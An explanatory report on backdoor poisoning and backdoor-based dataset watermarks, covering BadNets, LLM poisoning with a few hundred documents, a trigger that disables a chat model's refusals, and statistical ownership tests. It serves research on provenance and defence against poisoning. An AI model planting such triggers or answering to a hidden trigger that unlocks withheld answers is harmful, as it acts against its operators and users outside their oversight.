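# Dataset Watermarks and Backdoor Poisoning as One Dual-Use Technique

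## What are backdoors and dataset watermarks, and why does anyone plant them?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern in the input, and a payload, which is what the model does when that pattern appears. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves like one without a backdoor. The term applies whatever the backdoor's purpose. A backdoor is malicious if someone plants it to make the model act against the interests of its operator or users.

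A dataset watermark, or provenance mark, is a deliberate change to a dataset meant to leave a detectable trace in models trained on it. The data's owner can later test a suspect model for the trace, which researchers call dataset ownership verification. Many of these marks, called backdoor watermarks, plant a backdoor using methods taken directly from the literature on attacks, so a hidden trigger in a model may be either an attack or an owner's mark. Others plant no backdoor and only shift a model's confidence or word statistics.

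### How a model picks up a trigger

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, for instance the digits 0 to 9. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The trainer shows the model labelled examples, measures with a loss function how far the model's answers lie from the given labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink that distance. With inputs $x_i$, labels $z_i$ and $S$ examples, training looks for the weights

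$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right),$$

where $F_{\Theta}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Nothing in this sum refers to what a digit is. If some regularity in the examples helps to lower the loss, training can build it into the weights, whether or not the trainer knows that the regularity is there.

Poisoning takes advantage of this. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), gives an example using handwritten digits. Somebody stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of a small share of the images and changes their labels to 0. A trainer then trains a model on the whole collection. The model still learns to tell a 3 from a 7 from the unstamped images. The stamped images show different digits but all have the square and the label 0, so the model can fit them by answering 0 whenever the square appears.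 The finished model reads ordinary digits correctly and reads any digit with the square as a 0. The square is the trigger and the answer 0 is the payload. Trainers normally check a model on images they kept out of training, but this check misses the backdoor because none of those images has the square.

A language model learns from running text instead of labelled pictures. Training adjusts its weights to give a high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in each passage. The trigger can be a phrase, and the payload is then a particular way of continuing the text after it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made poisoned documents from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns from enough of these documents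 writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

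### Measuring what the change did

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning attacks as adversarial attacks during the training stage. These include availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs; targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs; and backdoor poisoning, which affects inputs that contain a trigger. The definition assumes an adversary, but a data owner can alter their own data in the same way. The share of altered examples is called the poisoning rate, or the watermarking rate when the purpose is provenance.

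To check whether a backdoor took hold, a tester adds the trigger to fresh inputs and measures the share that produce the payload. Attackers call this share the attack success rate (ASR). An owner who measures it as proof can call it the verification success rate (VSR), but usage varies. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses ASR for the owner's test too. Testers also report accuracy on clean inputs, because both attackers and owners want the model to work normally when the trigger is absent.

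In the black-square example, anyone looking through the data might notice a 7 with the label 0. Clean-label changes avoid this by leaving every label correct. Someone who wants the square to mean 0 adds it only to images of real zeros. But the model can already recognise a zero by its shape, so it may not learn to rely on the square. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one remedy, which is to distort the chosen images slightly first so that their natural features become less useful and the model relies more on the trigger. Clean-label changes are harder to spot, but according to NIST they typically require more altered examples.

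An owner who gets a suspicious result also has to consider whether it could be luck. To judge this, the owner can compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the model had no link between the trigger and the payload. A small p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it is not the probability that the trainer is innocent. Many tests use a cut-off of 0.05, which allows a false alarm in at most one case in twenty when no link exists and the test's assumptions hold.

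### The four parties

Four parties appear in nearly every account of the subject, and they differ in what they can see and change.

| Party | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The dataset and the marks in it; usually only the outputs of a suspect model | The dataset, until its release |
| Model trainer | The dataset as received, the training process and the finished model, but no list of altered examples | The data before training, the training process and the model |
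| Attacker | The trigger, the payload and the examples they altered | Some training examples, and in some cases the training process or the weights |
| Auditor | The outputs of a suspect model, and sometimes its weights or training data | Only the questions they put to the model |

An auditor with black-box access can query a model but cannot see its weights or training data. White-box access includes the weights. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 papers on dataset copyright auditing in *SoK* and found that most methods need only black-box access, which they call the most general and most challenging setting. Some services return a probability for every label, while others return only the top label, which gives the auditor less information.

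The owner is often also the auditor, and the attacker may also be the trainer. How much an attacker controls depends on what the victim outsources. Li and colleagues point out that if a user downloads a dataset, the attacker controls only the data, and the user can clean it and oversee the training. If the user hands training to a cloud platform, the attacker controls the training too, and the user can only try to repair the finished model. A data owner who plants a mark is like the attacker who supplies a dataset, since neither controls what happens after the release.

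In work on poisoning, the trainer is the victim, and filtering out suspicious examples is a defence. In the watermarking literature, Du and colleagues instead call the trainer the adversary, a company that profits from data it had no right to use, and the same filtering becomes a way to escape detection. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) raises a case that fits neither description, that of an authorised user who trains on altered data without knowing it.

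An auditor may not know at first whether they are dealing with a watermark or a malicious backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that an unusual output does not by itself identify a model's origin or show that anyone had malicious intent.

### Why attackers and owners do it

Attackers plant backdoors to control models in ways that ordinary testing tends to miss. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They also stress that training data is exposed to tampering because much of it comes from the public web, where outsiders can alter pages.

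NIST lists three real cases of poisoning. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family of ransomware. In each case the system kept learning from what strangers sent it. NIST doesn't describe a trigger in any of the three, so they are evidence that outsiders can corrupt training data, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

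Data owners struggle to enforce limits on how their data is used. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, observe that almost all public datasets allow academic or educational use and forbid commercial use without permission, but there is no good way to ensure compliance. Data can also be leaked or scraped. Du and colleagues cite a report that 40% of US employees leaving a job took data they had generated there, and they also cite Clearview AI, which gathered more than 3 billion images from public sources for face recognition. Once a model has been trained on the data, the owner can rarely detect it there. *HoneyImage* (2025) argues that this is why owners need a test that works without access to the training process.

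A watermark is one of several ways to protect a dataset. An owner can instead add perturbations that stop models from learning anything useful, but Zhu and colleagues object that this blocks legitimate users too. Membership inference leaves the data unchanged and checks for signs, such as unusually high confidence, that a model was trained on particular examples. It can protect datasets that are already public, but it is prone to false positives. A backdoor watermark gives a more distinctive signal because the owner chose the trigger and the response. However, the owner has to alter the data, sometimes visibly, and every authorised user who trains on it gets a model with a backdoor.

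Individual users can plant triggers too, not just owners of whole datasets. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a scheme in which users put a trigger in part of their own data, ask a company to delete the data, and later test whether the company's model still reacts to the trigger.

### Three things called watermarks

The word "watermark" has three meanings in machine learning, depending on where the mark sits.

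A content watermark is a pattern in generated text or images that lets people recognise which system produced them. It need not reveal anything about the data used to train the model.

A model watermark is embedded in a model to help its owner recognise stolen copies. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, distinguishes two ways to make one. The owner can write a string of bits into the weights, which generally requires white-box access to read back. Or the owner can train the model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, which anyone who knows the set can check by querying the model. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) calls backdoor-style behaviour a natural way to create such a hidden relation between input and output. In *BackFlush* (2026), a language model's owner generates a secret key and uses it to embed a watermark and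 later verify it.

A dataset watermark is placed in the training examples, and a model acquires it only by training on them. Backdoor watermarks are one kind. Another is "radioactive data", which *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a small shift in the examples' features that statistical tests can detect in the trained model. According to the same paper, work on large models has concentrated on outputs and weights and has comparatively neglected dataset ownership.

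The rest of this report focuses on dataset watermarks. Experiments on model watermarks are often relevant too, because many of these watermarks are also backdoors. The comparison is limited because a model's owner runs the training and can repeat the secret examples as often as needed, while a dataset's owner depends on a stranger's training run to plant the mark.

### From BadNets to marked datasets

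NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They worried that companies and researchers were outsourcing model training to cloud services. Acting as a dishonest service, they added images of digits with bright pixels in the bottom right corner to the training set, under false labels. In one version, they labelled every marked digit as the next digit up. The resulting model misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a model trained without the added images, and gave the planted answer for more than 99% of marked digits. They also found filters in the network's first layer dedicated to detecting the trigger pixels.

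They then tested a backdoor on US traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the effect remained after they retrained the model on clean images of Swedish signs, with accuracy at 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

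This durability harms a model's users but helps anyone who wants a lasting mark. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used it for companies that sell trained models and fear illegal copies. They gave 100 abstract images random labels and trained a classifier on them along with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The marked model returned the planted label for all 100 images. An unmarked model did so for 7% of them, about what guessing among ten labels would give. Accuracy on normal test images was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without.

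They also argued mathematically that a hard-to-remove backdoor and a cryptographic commitment (a way to seal a value so that it can be revealed later but not changed) are enough to build a watermark. They thought it was no coincidence that attacks and watermarks relied on the same properties of neural networks.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, put the watermark in the data instead of the model. They used the BadNets method unchanged, and also a second attack that blends the trigger faintly into the image. They added a small white square or a black line to 5% of the training images, gave those images a single target label, and trained two common types of network on the result. The BadNets version of the white square made the networks predict the target label for about 97% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for only 74% to 79% of images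 from GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

The ownership test used 100 images at a time with a cut-off of 0.05, and it detected the mark in every trial, even where the trigger often failed. All the models in those trials had been trained on marked data in the standard way, with no attempt to remove the mark. The trials show that the test can find a mark under good conditions, but not how often it would wrongly flag a model trained without the marked data.

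Researchers still turn attacks into watermarks this way. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) examined six published attacks on contrastive learning, a method that trains image models by comparing examples. Two were unsuitable because they required knowing the classes of the later task, and the other four became dataset watermarks. Newer designs also adapt the mark to particular kinds of data. *X-Mark* (2026), for example, uses a clean-label backdoor to mark medical images, so that their owners can release them for research and later test a commercial model for signs of unauthorised use.

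## In what sense are the two the same technique?

When a provenance mark works by planting a backdoor, the data owner prepares the data the same way an attacker would, and training on it produces the same kind of model. The purposes differ, but most evidence of the purpose lies outside the model. The two techniques overlap only partly, because some attacks need more control than a data owner has and some provenance marks don't plant a backdoor.

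### The embedding step

In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li and colleagues first describe how an attacker poisons a dataset and then use the same description for their watermark. It starts from a clean dataset of $S$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $z_i$, and has four steps:

1. Choose a subset $P$ of the examples. Its share of the dataset, $\gamma = |P|/S$, is the poisoning rate or watermarking rate.
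2. Apply a trigger function $G$ to each chosen input.
3. Change the label of each chosen example to a target label $t$.
4. Put the altered examples back among the untouched ones, and let someone train on the result as usual.

The altered dataset is therefore

$$D' = \{(x_i, z_i) : i \notin P\} \cup \{(G(x_i), t) : i \in P\}.$$

The function $G$ determines what the trigger looks like. The blended attack fades a pattern $r$ into the image using $G(x) = (1-\alpha) \otimes x + \alpha \otimes r$, where $\alpha$ is the pattern's strength at each pixel and $\otimes$ is pixelwise multiplication. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 inside the trigger area, which makes the pattern faint. Setting it to 1 inside a small area and 0 everywhere else produces the solid patch of a BadNets attack. Clean-label methods skip the third step by choosing examples that already belong to the target class.

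Li and colleagues write that their watermarking process "is the same as the generation of the poisoned dataset". This is true of attacks that work through the data alone. Li and colleagues distinguish these "poison-only" attacks from attacks that also interfere with training and from attacks that edit the finished model. A data owner can use only poison-only attacks to watermark a dataset.

The original BadNets experiments went a little beyond that group. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies of images and kept the originals, which a data owner could also do. But they were acting as a dishonest training service, and in some runs they changed training settings, such as the step size, to make training succeed. Neither a data owner nor an attacker who only supplies data can change those settings.

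### The two-part loss

Training minimises the total loss over all examples. On the altered dataset, that total splits into two sums:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \sum_{i \notin P} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right) + \sum_{i \in P} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(G(x_i)), t\right).$$

The first sum rewards the model for correct answers on ordinary inputs, and the second rewards it for giving the target label when the trigger is present. Neither sum depends on who chose $G$ and $t$, or why.

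Papers with opposite aims use this loss. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) studies malicious backdoors in language models. It combines a loss that preserves clean behaviour with a loss that enforces the triggered behaviour, and uses a weight $\lambda$ to set the backdoor's strength. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two parts and the same weight for backdoors meant to be useful, and calls the second part the "functional task". *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) weights both parts equally and describes the triggered data as serving "benign or malicious purposes".

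Someone who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ directly, while someone who controls only the data determines it by how many examples they alter. Dividing the sums above by the number of clean examples gives the average clean loss plus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average triggered loss. At a rate of 1%, the triggered loss therefore has a weight of about 0.01. An attacker and an owner who alter the same share of the data get the same weight.

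They also want similar results. According to *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), a successful attack produces the planted answer on triggered inputs and preserves accuracy on clean ones. In their work on black-box verification, Li and colleagues require a watermark to be distinctive, harmless and stealthy. "Harmless" here means that accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly falls, not that the trigger couldn't be used to do harm.

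### One dataset, read as an attack and as a mark

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose someone picks 500 of them (1%) at random, draws a 3×3 checkerboard in the corner of each, and labels them all "truck". The checkerboard covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels. About 50 of the chosen images will already show trucks, so about 450 receive a false label. Zhu and colleagues used a checkerboard of the same size when they tested BadNets as a watermark, but they altered 10% of the images.

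As with the black square on the digits, a model can fit those 450 labels by predicting "truck" whenever the checkerboard appears, without losing accuracy on the other 49,500 images.

Now suppose the person is an attacker who uploads the altered images to a public download site. A company trains a classifier on them, tests it on clean images and finds that it works well. The attacker can then add nine pixels to a picture of a ship and make the company's classifier label it a truck.

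Suppose instead that the person works for a university that owns the images and releases them for research only. The university keeps the checkerboard and the target label secret. When a company starts selling a suspiciously good classifier, the university tests it on 100 pictures that don't show trucks, once with the checkerboard and once without. If the classifier's probability for "truck" jumps when the checkerboard is present, the university has evidence that the company used its data.

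The 50,000 files are identical in both stories. If the two companies also used the same code, starting weights and order of examples, they would end up with the same model.

A successful watermark would also produce the same measurements as a successful attack. In the black-box verification experiments, Li and colleagues marked 10% of CIFAR-10 with a BadNets cross and trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.92%, compared with 92.13% when trained without the mark, and it gave the planted label for every stamped test image. They also report that almost all the attacks they tried still had a high success rate with only about 1% of the data altered.

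A backdoor that is too weak for an attacker can still be good enough for an owner. An attacker usually wants the trigger to work almost every time, while an owner needs only a difference that a statistical test can detect over many queries. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* describes attacks on models trained by contrastive learning, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and "truck" as the target. One of them, SSL-Backdoor, succeeded about 13% to 39% of the time, depending on the training method, which is poor for an attack when guessing would give 10%. The researchers kept it as a candidate watermark because the models still represented images stamped with the trigger in similar ways, whatever the images showed, and they based their ownership test on that similarity instead of the success rate.

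### How researchers describe the overlap

Luo and Chow say most directly that watermarks and malicious backdoors are "the same technique", namely "a specific trigger-output pair embedded into a model". They use "watermark" for a backdoor with a benign purpose and "malicious backdoor" for one meant to control the model. They study federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server combines the copies. A client can plant a trigger to prove later that it contributed. The defence Luo and Chow propose treats watermarks and malicious backdoors alike.

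People in industry have said much the same. In Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, Beat Buesser of IBM Research calls backdoor poisoning and watermarking "two sides of the same technique" and says they differ mainly in the user's goal. He considers a trigger malicious if it is meant to control the model after training, and benign if it is meant to verify ownership. Sofiane Lounici of SAP Labs France told the magazine that researchers first adapted existing backdoor methods for watermarking and soon developed new ones specifically for it. He said a new technique could now be useful for either attacks or watermarking.

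Both men were talking mainly about model watermarks, where the model's owner also trains it. Companies already offer tools for these. According to NXP's *SECURING MACHINE LEARNING*, the chipmaker's software combines training images from one class with a secret drawing supplied by the developer and labels them as a different class. These are the second and third steps of the procedure above.

Attackers can also borrow from watermarking. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for concealing information in images and other media, describes how an attacker can embed watermarks in training images to cause misclassification. It warns that methods developed to protect intellectual property will inevitably also help people hide backdoors.

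Adi and colleagues show mathematically how to turn a backdoor into a model watermark, but they do not show that every watermark contains a backdoor.

### Backdoor4Good

Backdoor4Good, a set of tests for useful backdoors in language models, defines each backdoor by three parts: a trigger $T$, an activation mechanism $A$ that detects the trigger, and a utility function $U$ that gives the desired response. If $A$ detects $T$ in an input $x$, the model responds with $U(x)$. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary answer, $f(x)$.

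Only the names in the Backdoor4Good definition are new. Gu and colleagues described their attack in 2017 with one function that returns 1 when an input contains the trigger and another that gives the planted label. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023), which proposes a clean-label dataset watermark, also defines a backdoor by a trigger detector and a function that determines the output when the detector returns 1. Backdoor4Good uses "utility" to mean that the response is desirable, but the definition works equally well if $U$ is harmful.

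Li and colleagues tested the idea on four chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B. They put the triggers in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. There were four tasks:

- **Safety:** the trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests.
- **Style:** the trigger makes the model open its answers with a fixed, friendly sentence.
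- **Access control:** the trigger unlocks privileged answers, and without it the model gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere.
- **Model identity:** the trigger makes the model output a fixed string naming its maker, which works as a model watermark.

For each task, they fine-tuned the models on 200 clean examples and 200 examples with the trigger. They report that the planted behaviour appeared in an average of 97% of tests with the trigger and in under 2% of tests without it. (The sixteen results in their table average 98.5%.) The weakest result was access control on Gemma, at 82%. Llama-3.1 and Qwen needed only 10 to 20 triggered examples to respond to the trigger almost every time. Both models still responded reliably when all four backdoors were planted in one model, but Gemma's access control became much weaker.

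The evidence that the models kept their general abilities is less convincing. Li and colleagues report only marginal changes on five standard tests. One of these, RTE, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and every model scored 50% on it for every task. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about the same score, so this test couldn't have revealed much damage.

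The experiments show that a backdoor's mechanism works with useful payloads, at least when the person planting it controls the fine-tuning. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, far more than a data owner could expect in a stranger's training run. The researchers didn't train matching models with harmful payloads, so that half of the comparison has to come from other studies. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. Their model has the same structure as Backdoor4Good's access control, since in both cases a phrase unlocks answers that the model otherwise withholds. The two cases differ in whether the person who knows the phrase is entitled to the answers.

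### A signature check that serves four purposes

Gu and colleagues explained backdoors by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the input, the other looks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger detector override the classifier. Their attacker couldn't add a network without the customer noticing, so the attacker had to train the detector into the original network's weights. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built something close to the two-network version, based on a theoretical design that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022.

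Their detector checks digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a new message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The detector runs next to an ordinary image classifier and can replace the classifier's answer if it finds a valid signature.

The attack hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixel values, where people can't see the change. When the detector found a valid signature, it changed the classifier's output to rank a wrong class first.

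They then used the same kind of check for three protective purposes. The first is a watermark. The owner gives an auditor 100 images and their signatures, and the system returns the agreed labels only if the signatures are valid. The second is user authentication, where people with a valid key get the classifier's real answers and everyone else gets useless ones. The third is leak tracing. Each customer's copy of the model assigns a different set of labels to the same 100 images, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

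| Use (results on CIFAR-10) | With the valid signature or key | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.80% of test images classified correctly | 92.29% |
| Watermark | 100% of the owner's images given the agreed labels | 14% |
| User authentication | 92.26% of test images classified correctly | 9.91% |
| Leak tracing | 100% agreement with that customer's labels | 10.04% agreement, on average, with another customer's labels |

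In both cases, the model checks for a key, and the builder decides how it responds when the key is present. For authentication, the builder reverses the attack's setup, so that a valid key produces correct answers instead of wrong ones.

In Ngo and colleagues' method, the builder attaches the detector to the classifier as a separate component, so changes to the classifier's weights don't affect it. A model doesn't acquire this component by training on examples, so a data owner couldn't use the method to mark a dataset. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the design also relies on outsiders having only black-box access. Their work supports the claim that a trigger has no built-in purpose, but it isn't evidence about data poisoning.

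### What does differ

Four things separate a backdoor watermark from a malicious backdoor.

| | Malicious backdoor | Backdoor watermark | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the trigger | The attacker | The data owner, and perhaps an auditor | Outside the model |
| What the payload does | Whatever helps the attacker | Gives an answer that the owner can recognise | In the model |
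| Who knows about it | Only the attacker and any accomplices | The owner, and authorised users if the owner tells them | Outside the model |
| Whether there is a verification step | None needed | A test that the owner runs on suspect models | Outside the model |

The CIFAR-10 example shows why three of the four are outside the model. The university could give its trigger to an auditor, tell every authorised user about it, or write down a detailed test procedure, and no weight in any trained model would change. The payload is different because training puts it in the weights. An auditor who finds the trigger can see that it leads to "truck", but can infer little about purpose from that, since the attacker and the university both chose "truck".

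An owner's duty to disclose a mark is also outside the model. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the example of an artist who distributes work through a copyright protection system that alters the images to prevent unauthorised use. According to the paper, whoever runs the system is responsible for telling clients and authorised users that the data has changed. In Luo and Chow's setting, all clients are allowed to plant watermarks, and the malicious ones abuse that permission. The permission comes from an agreement between the clients, and a client's model doesn't show whether the client kept to it.

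Backdoor4Good is less clear on this point. It describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent, unlike malicious ones, which depend on stealth. But in its own tests, the model's owner controls the triggers, and end users can't see them.

The clearest addition that a watermark makes is verification. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor watermark as two algorithms, Embed and Verify. Embed takes a clean dataset, a trigger, a target label and a rate, and returns the altered dataset. Verify takes a suspect model, the trigger and the target label, and returns 1 if the model shows the expected behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Embed is the same procedure as poisoning. Verify makes the scheme a watermark, but an attacker has everything needed to run it, and already sends the same kind of queries when measuring a backdoor's ASR.

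A good watermark also has to meet requirements that an attack doesn't. Adi and colleagues require a model watermark to leave accuracy almost unchanged and be hard to remove, which most attackers would want too. But they also require that nobody can use a key prepared in advance to claim models they have never seen, and that nobody can pass as the owner by knowing only the public part of the owner's key. Attackers don't need these last two protections, because they don't have to convince anyone that the backdoor is theirs.

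### When the trigger leaks

The model doesn't record who holds the trigger, so anyone who learns the university's checkerboard can make the company's classifier output "truck", just as an attacker could. They don't need to poison any data or retrain the model. Luo and Chow give a more serious example, in which someone marks a stop sign with a pattern that was originally a watermark, and a model classifies the sign as "Ahead Only".

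An owner or auditor could leak the trigger, and the suspect company can keep the triggered inputs it receives during the ownership test. The trigger can also be learned from the released dataset, which contains hundreds of marked examples. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li and colleagues used unusual fine detail to pick out the marked images, with more than 99% accuracy for most of the six methods they tested. If the mark is a fixed stamp like the checkerboard, the pattern those images share is the trigger. Li and colleagues also describe how an accused trainer could find the target label by running the images through its own model. They wanted to dispute ownership claims, but the same information would help someone who wanted to cause errors.

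Whether this matters in practice depends on where the model is used. The person with the trigger needs some way to put it into the model's inputs, and the target label has to be useful to them. Calling a ship a truck may do no damage in a program that sorts holiday photos, but misreading a stop sign could kill someone.

An owner can avoid a single target label by giving stamped images random labels, an untargeted watermark that Zhu and colleagues also tested. Someone who learns this trigger can't choose the model's answer but can still make the model fail. Gu and colleagues had used the same idea to attack a traffic-sign classifier, which then classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. Other researchers have tried to design marks whose triggers cause no harmful errors.

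### Marks that are not backdoors

The shared steps described so far apply only to marks with a trigger and a planted response. Radioactive data, for example, is meant to leave a measurable bias in the model and doesn't teach it to switch to a chosen answer when a pattern appears. The same is true of marks that only shift a model's confidence or word statistics.

Luo and Chow make the same distinction among model watermarks, between backdoor-based and "feature-based" ones. The Backdoor4Good paper also distinguishes backdoor-based watermarks from content watermarks such as Google's SynthID.

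Some tests for whether a model was trained on a dataset don't require marking the data. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* contrasts watermarks with dataset fingerprinting, which looks for the traces that any training data leaves in a model. One such method compares how a model represents its suspected training data with how it represents new data. Fingerprinting leaves no trigger for an attacker to steal, but the owner has no secret key, so another party could run the same comparison and falsely claim the dataset.

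## What does a positive watermark test prove about how a model was trained?

A positive test shows that a model responds to the owner's trigger and that the response isn't due to a lucky choice of test images. To conclude that the model learned the response from the owner's data, the owner also needs evidence that models trained without that data would rarely respond the same way. The usual test for backdoor watermarks checks this with only a few unmarked models. If the owner instead draws secret labels at random, the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate. Neither kind of test shows when the owner chose the trigger or whether the trainer had permission to use the data.

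### The paired test

A single triggered input proves little. *CBW* (2025), which is about marking voice recordings, points out that an unmarked classifier also gives the target label now and then, so the owner needs a statistical test. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li and colleagues compare each input with a triggered copy of itself. If a picture of a van already looks a little like a truck, it does so in both copies, and the comparison cancels this out. When the suspect model returns probabilities, the test has five steps:

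1. Pick $m$ ordinary inputs whose true label isn't the target label.
2. Query the model with each input and record the probability $P_b$ of the target label.
3. Add the trigger to the same inputs, query again and record the new probability $P_w$.
4. Run a one-tailed paired t-test, which compares the average rise from $P_b$ to $P_w$ with how much the rise varies between inputs.
5. If the p-value is below the cut-off, conclude that someone trained the model on the marked dataset.

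The null hypothesis $H_0$ and the alternative $H_1$ are

$$H_0: P_b + \tau = P_w, \qquad H_1: P_b + \tau < P_w,$$

where $\tau$ is a margin. Li and colleagues used 100 inputs and a margin of 0.2. The trigger therefore has to raise the probability of the target label by clearly more than 20 percentage points on average.

The experiments used six datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked points), with 10% of the training examples altered each time. The triggers were patterns on images, words or sentences in text, and small clusters of points attached to graphs. The experiments covered two types of model and four triggers for each dataset.

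| Dataset | Average rise, marked models | p-values, marked models | Largest rise, unmarked models (nearest power of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.93 to 0.99 | $10^{-56}$ to $10^{-163}$ | 0.001 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes (photographs) | 0.72 to 0.99 | $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-181}$ | 0.0001 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.86 to 0.92 | $10^{-39}$ to $10^{-76}$ | 0.01 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.99 to 1 | $10^{-111}$ to $10^{-281}$ | 0.001 |
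| COLLAB (scientific collaborations) | 0.83 to 0.92 | $10^{-43}$ to $10^{-60}$ | 0.1 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K (Reddit graphs) | 0.91 to 1 | $10^{-64}$ to $10^{-138}$ | 0.01 |

The p-value was 1 for every unmarked model and for marked models tested with the wrong trigger, because the rises were well below the margin.

Li and colleagues also worked out how often the trigger has to succeed. Let $W$ be the share of triggered inputs that get the target label, and let $\beta$ be an upper limit on that label's probability for clean inputs. The test is positive at significance level $\alpha$ if

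$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W-\beta-\tau) > t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W-W^2},$$

where $t_{1-\alpha}$ is the critical value of the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With 100 inputs, a margin of 0.2, a cut-off of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.05$, a success rate of about 33% is enough. This helps an owner whose mark is weak, but an innocent model that gave the target label to a third of triggered inputs would fail the test too.

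### When the model returns only labels

If the service hides its probabilities, the owner can see only the labels it gives to triggered inputs. The null hypothesis is then that these inputs don't get the target label. Li and colleagues test it with the Wilcoxon test, which ranks differences by size. The ranks depend on the arbitrary numbers the owner gave the classes. They advise choosing a target label near the middle of the numbering, because the test may otherwise miss a watermark whose trigger often fails. They also took test images from only a few classes to make the results more stable.

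The label-only test still detected every marked model and cleared every unmarked one, but its p-values were much larger, up to 0.018 on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective. It failed completely in one case in *Forging the Unforgeable*. The trigger, a faint line, worked on 81% of ImageNet pictures, yet Li and colleagues report a label-only p-value of 1. A negative result from this test is therefore weak evidence that a company didn't use the data.

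### What the p-value leaves out

The p-value in the paired test accounts only for luck in the choice of test inputs, so even a value of $10^{-132}$ is weaker proof than it looks. If the owner picked 100 other images, the same model would almost certainly respond the same way. Adding images makes the p-value smaller, but it gives no evidence about where the model learned the response. For a BadNets mark on CIFAR-10, the p-value fell from $10^{-46}$ with 20 images to $10^{-149}$ with 140.

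An accused company will want to know how often a model trained without the marked data would also test positive. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, write this false-positive rate as

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S \mid H_0\right].$$

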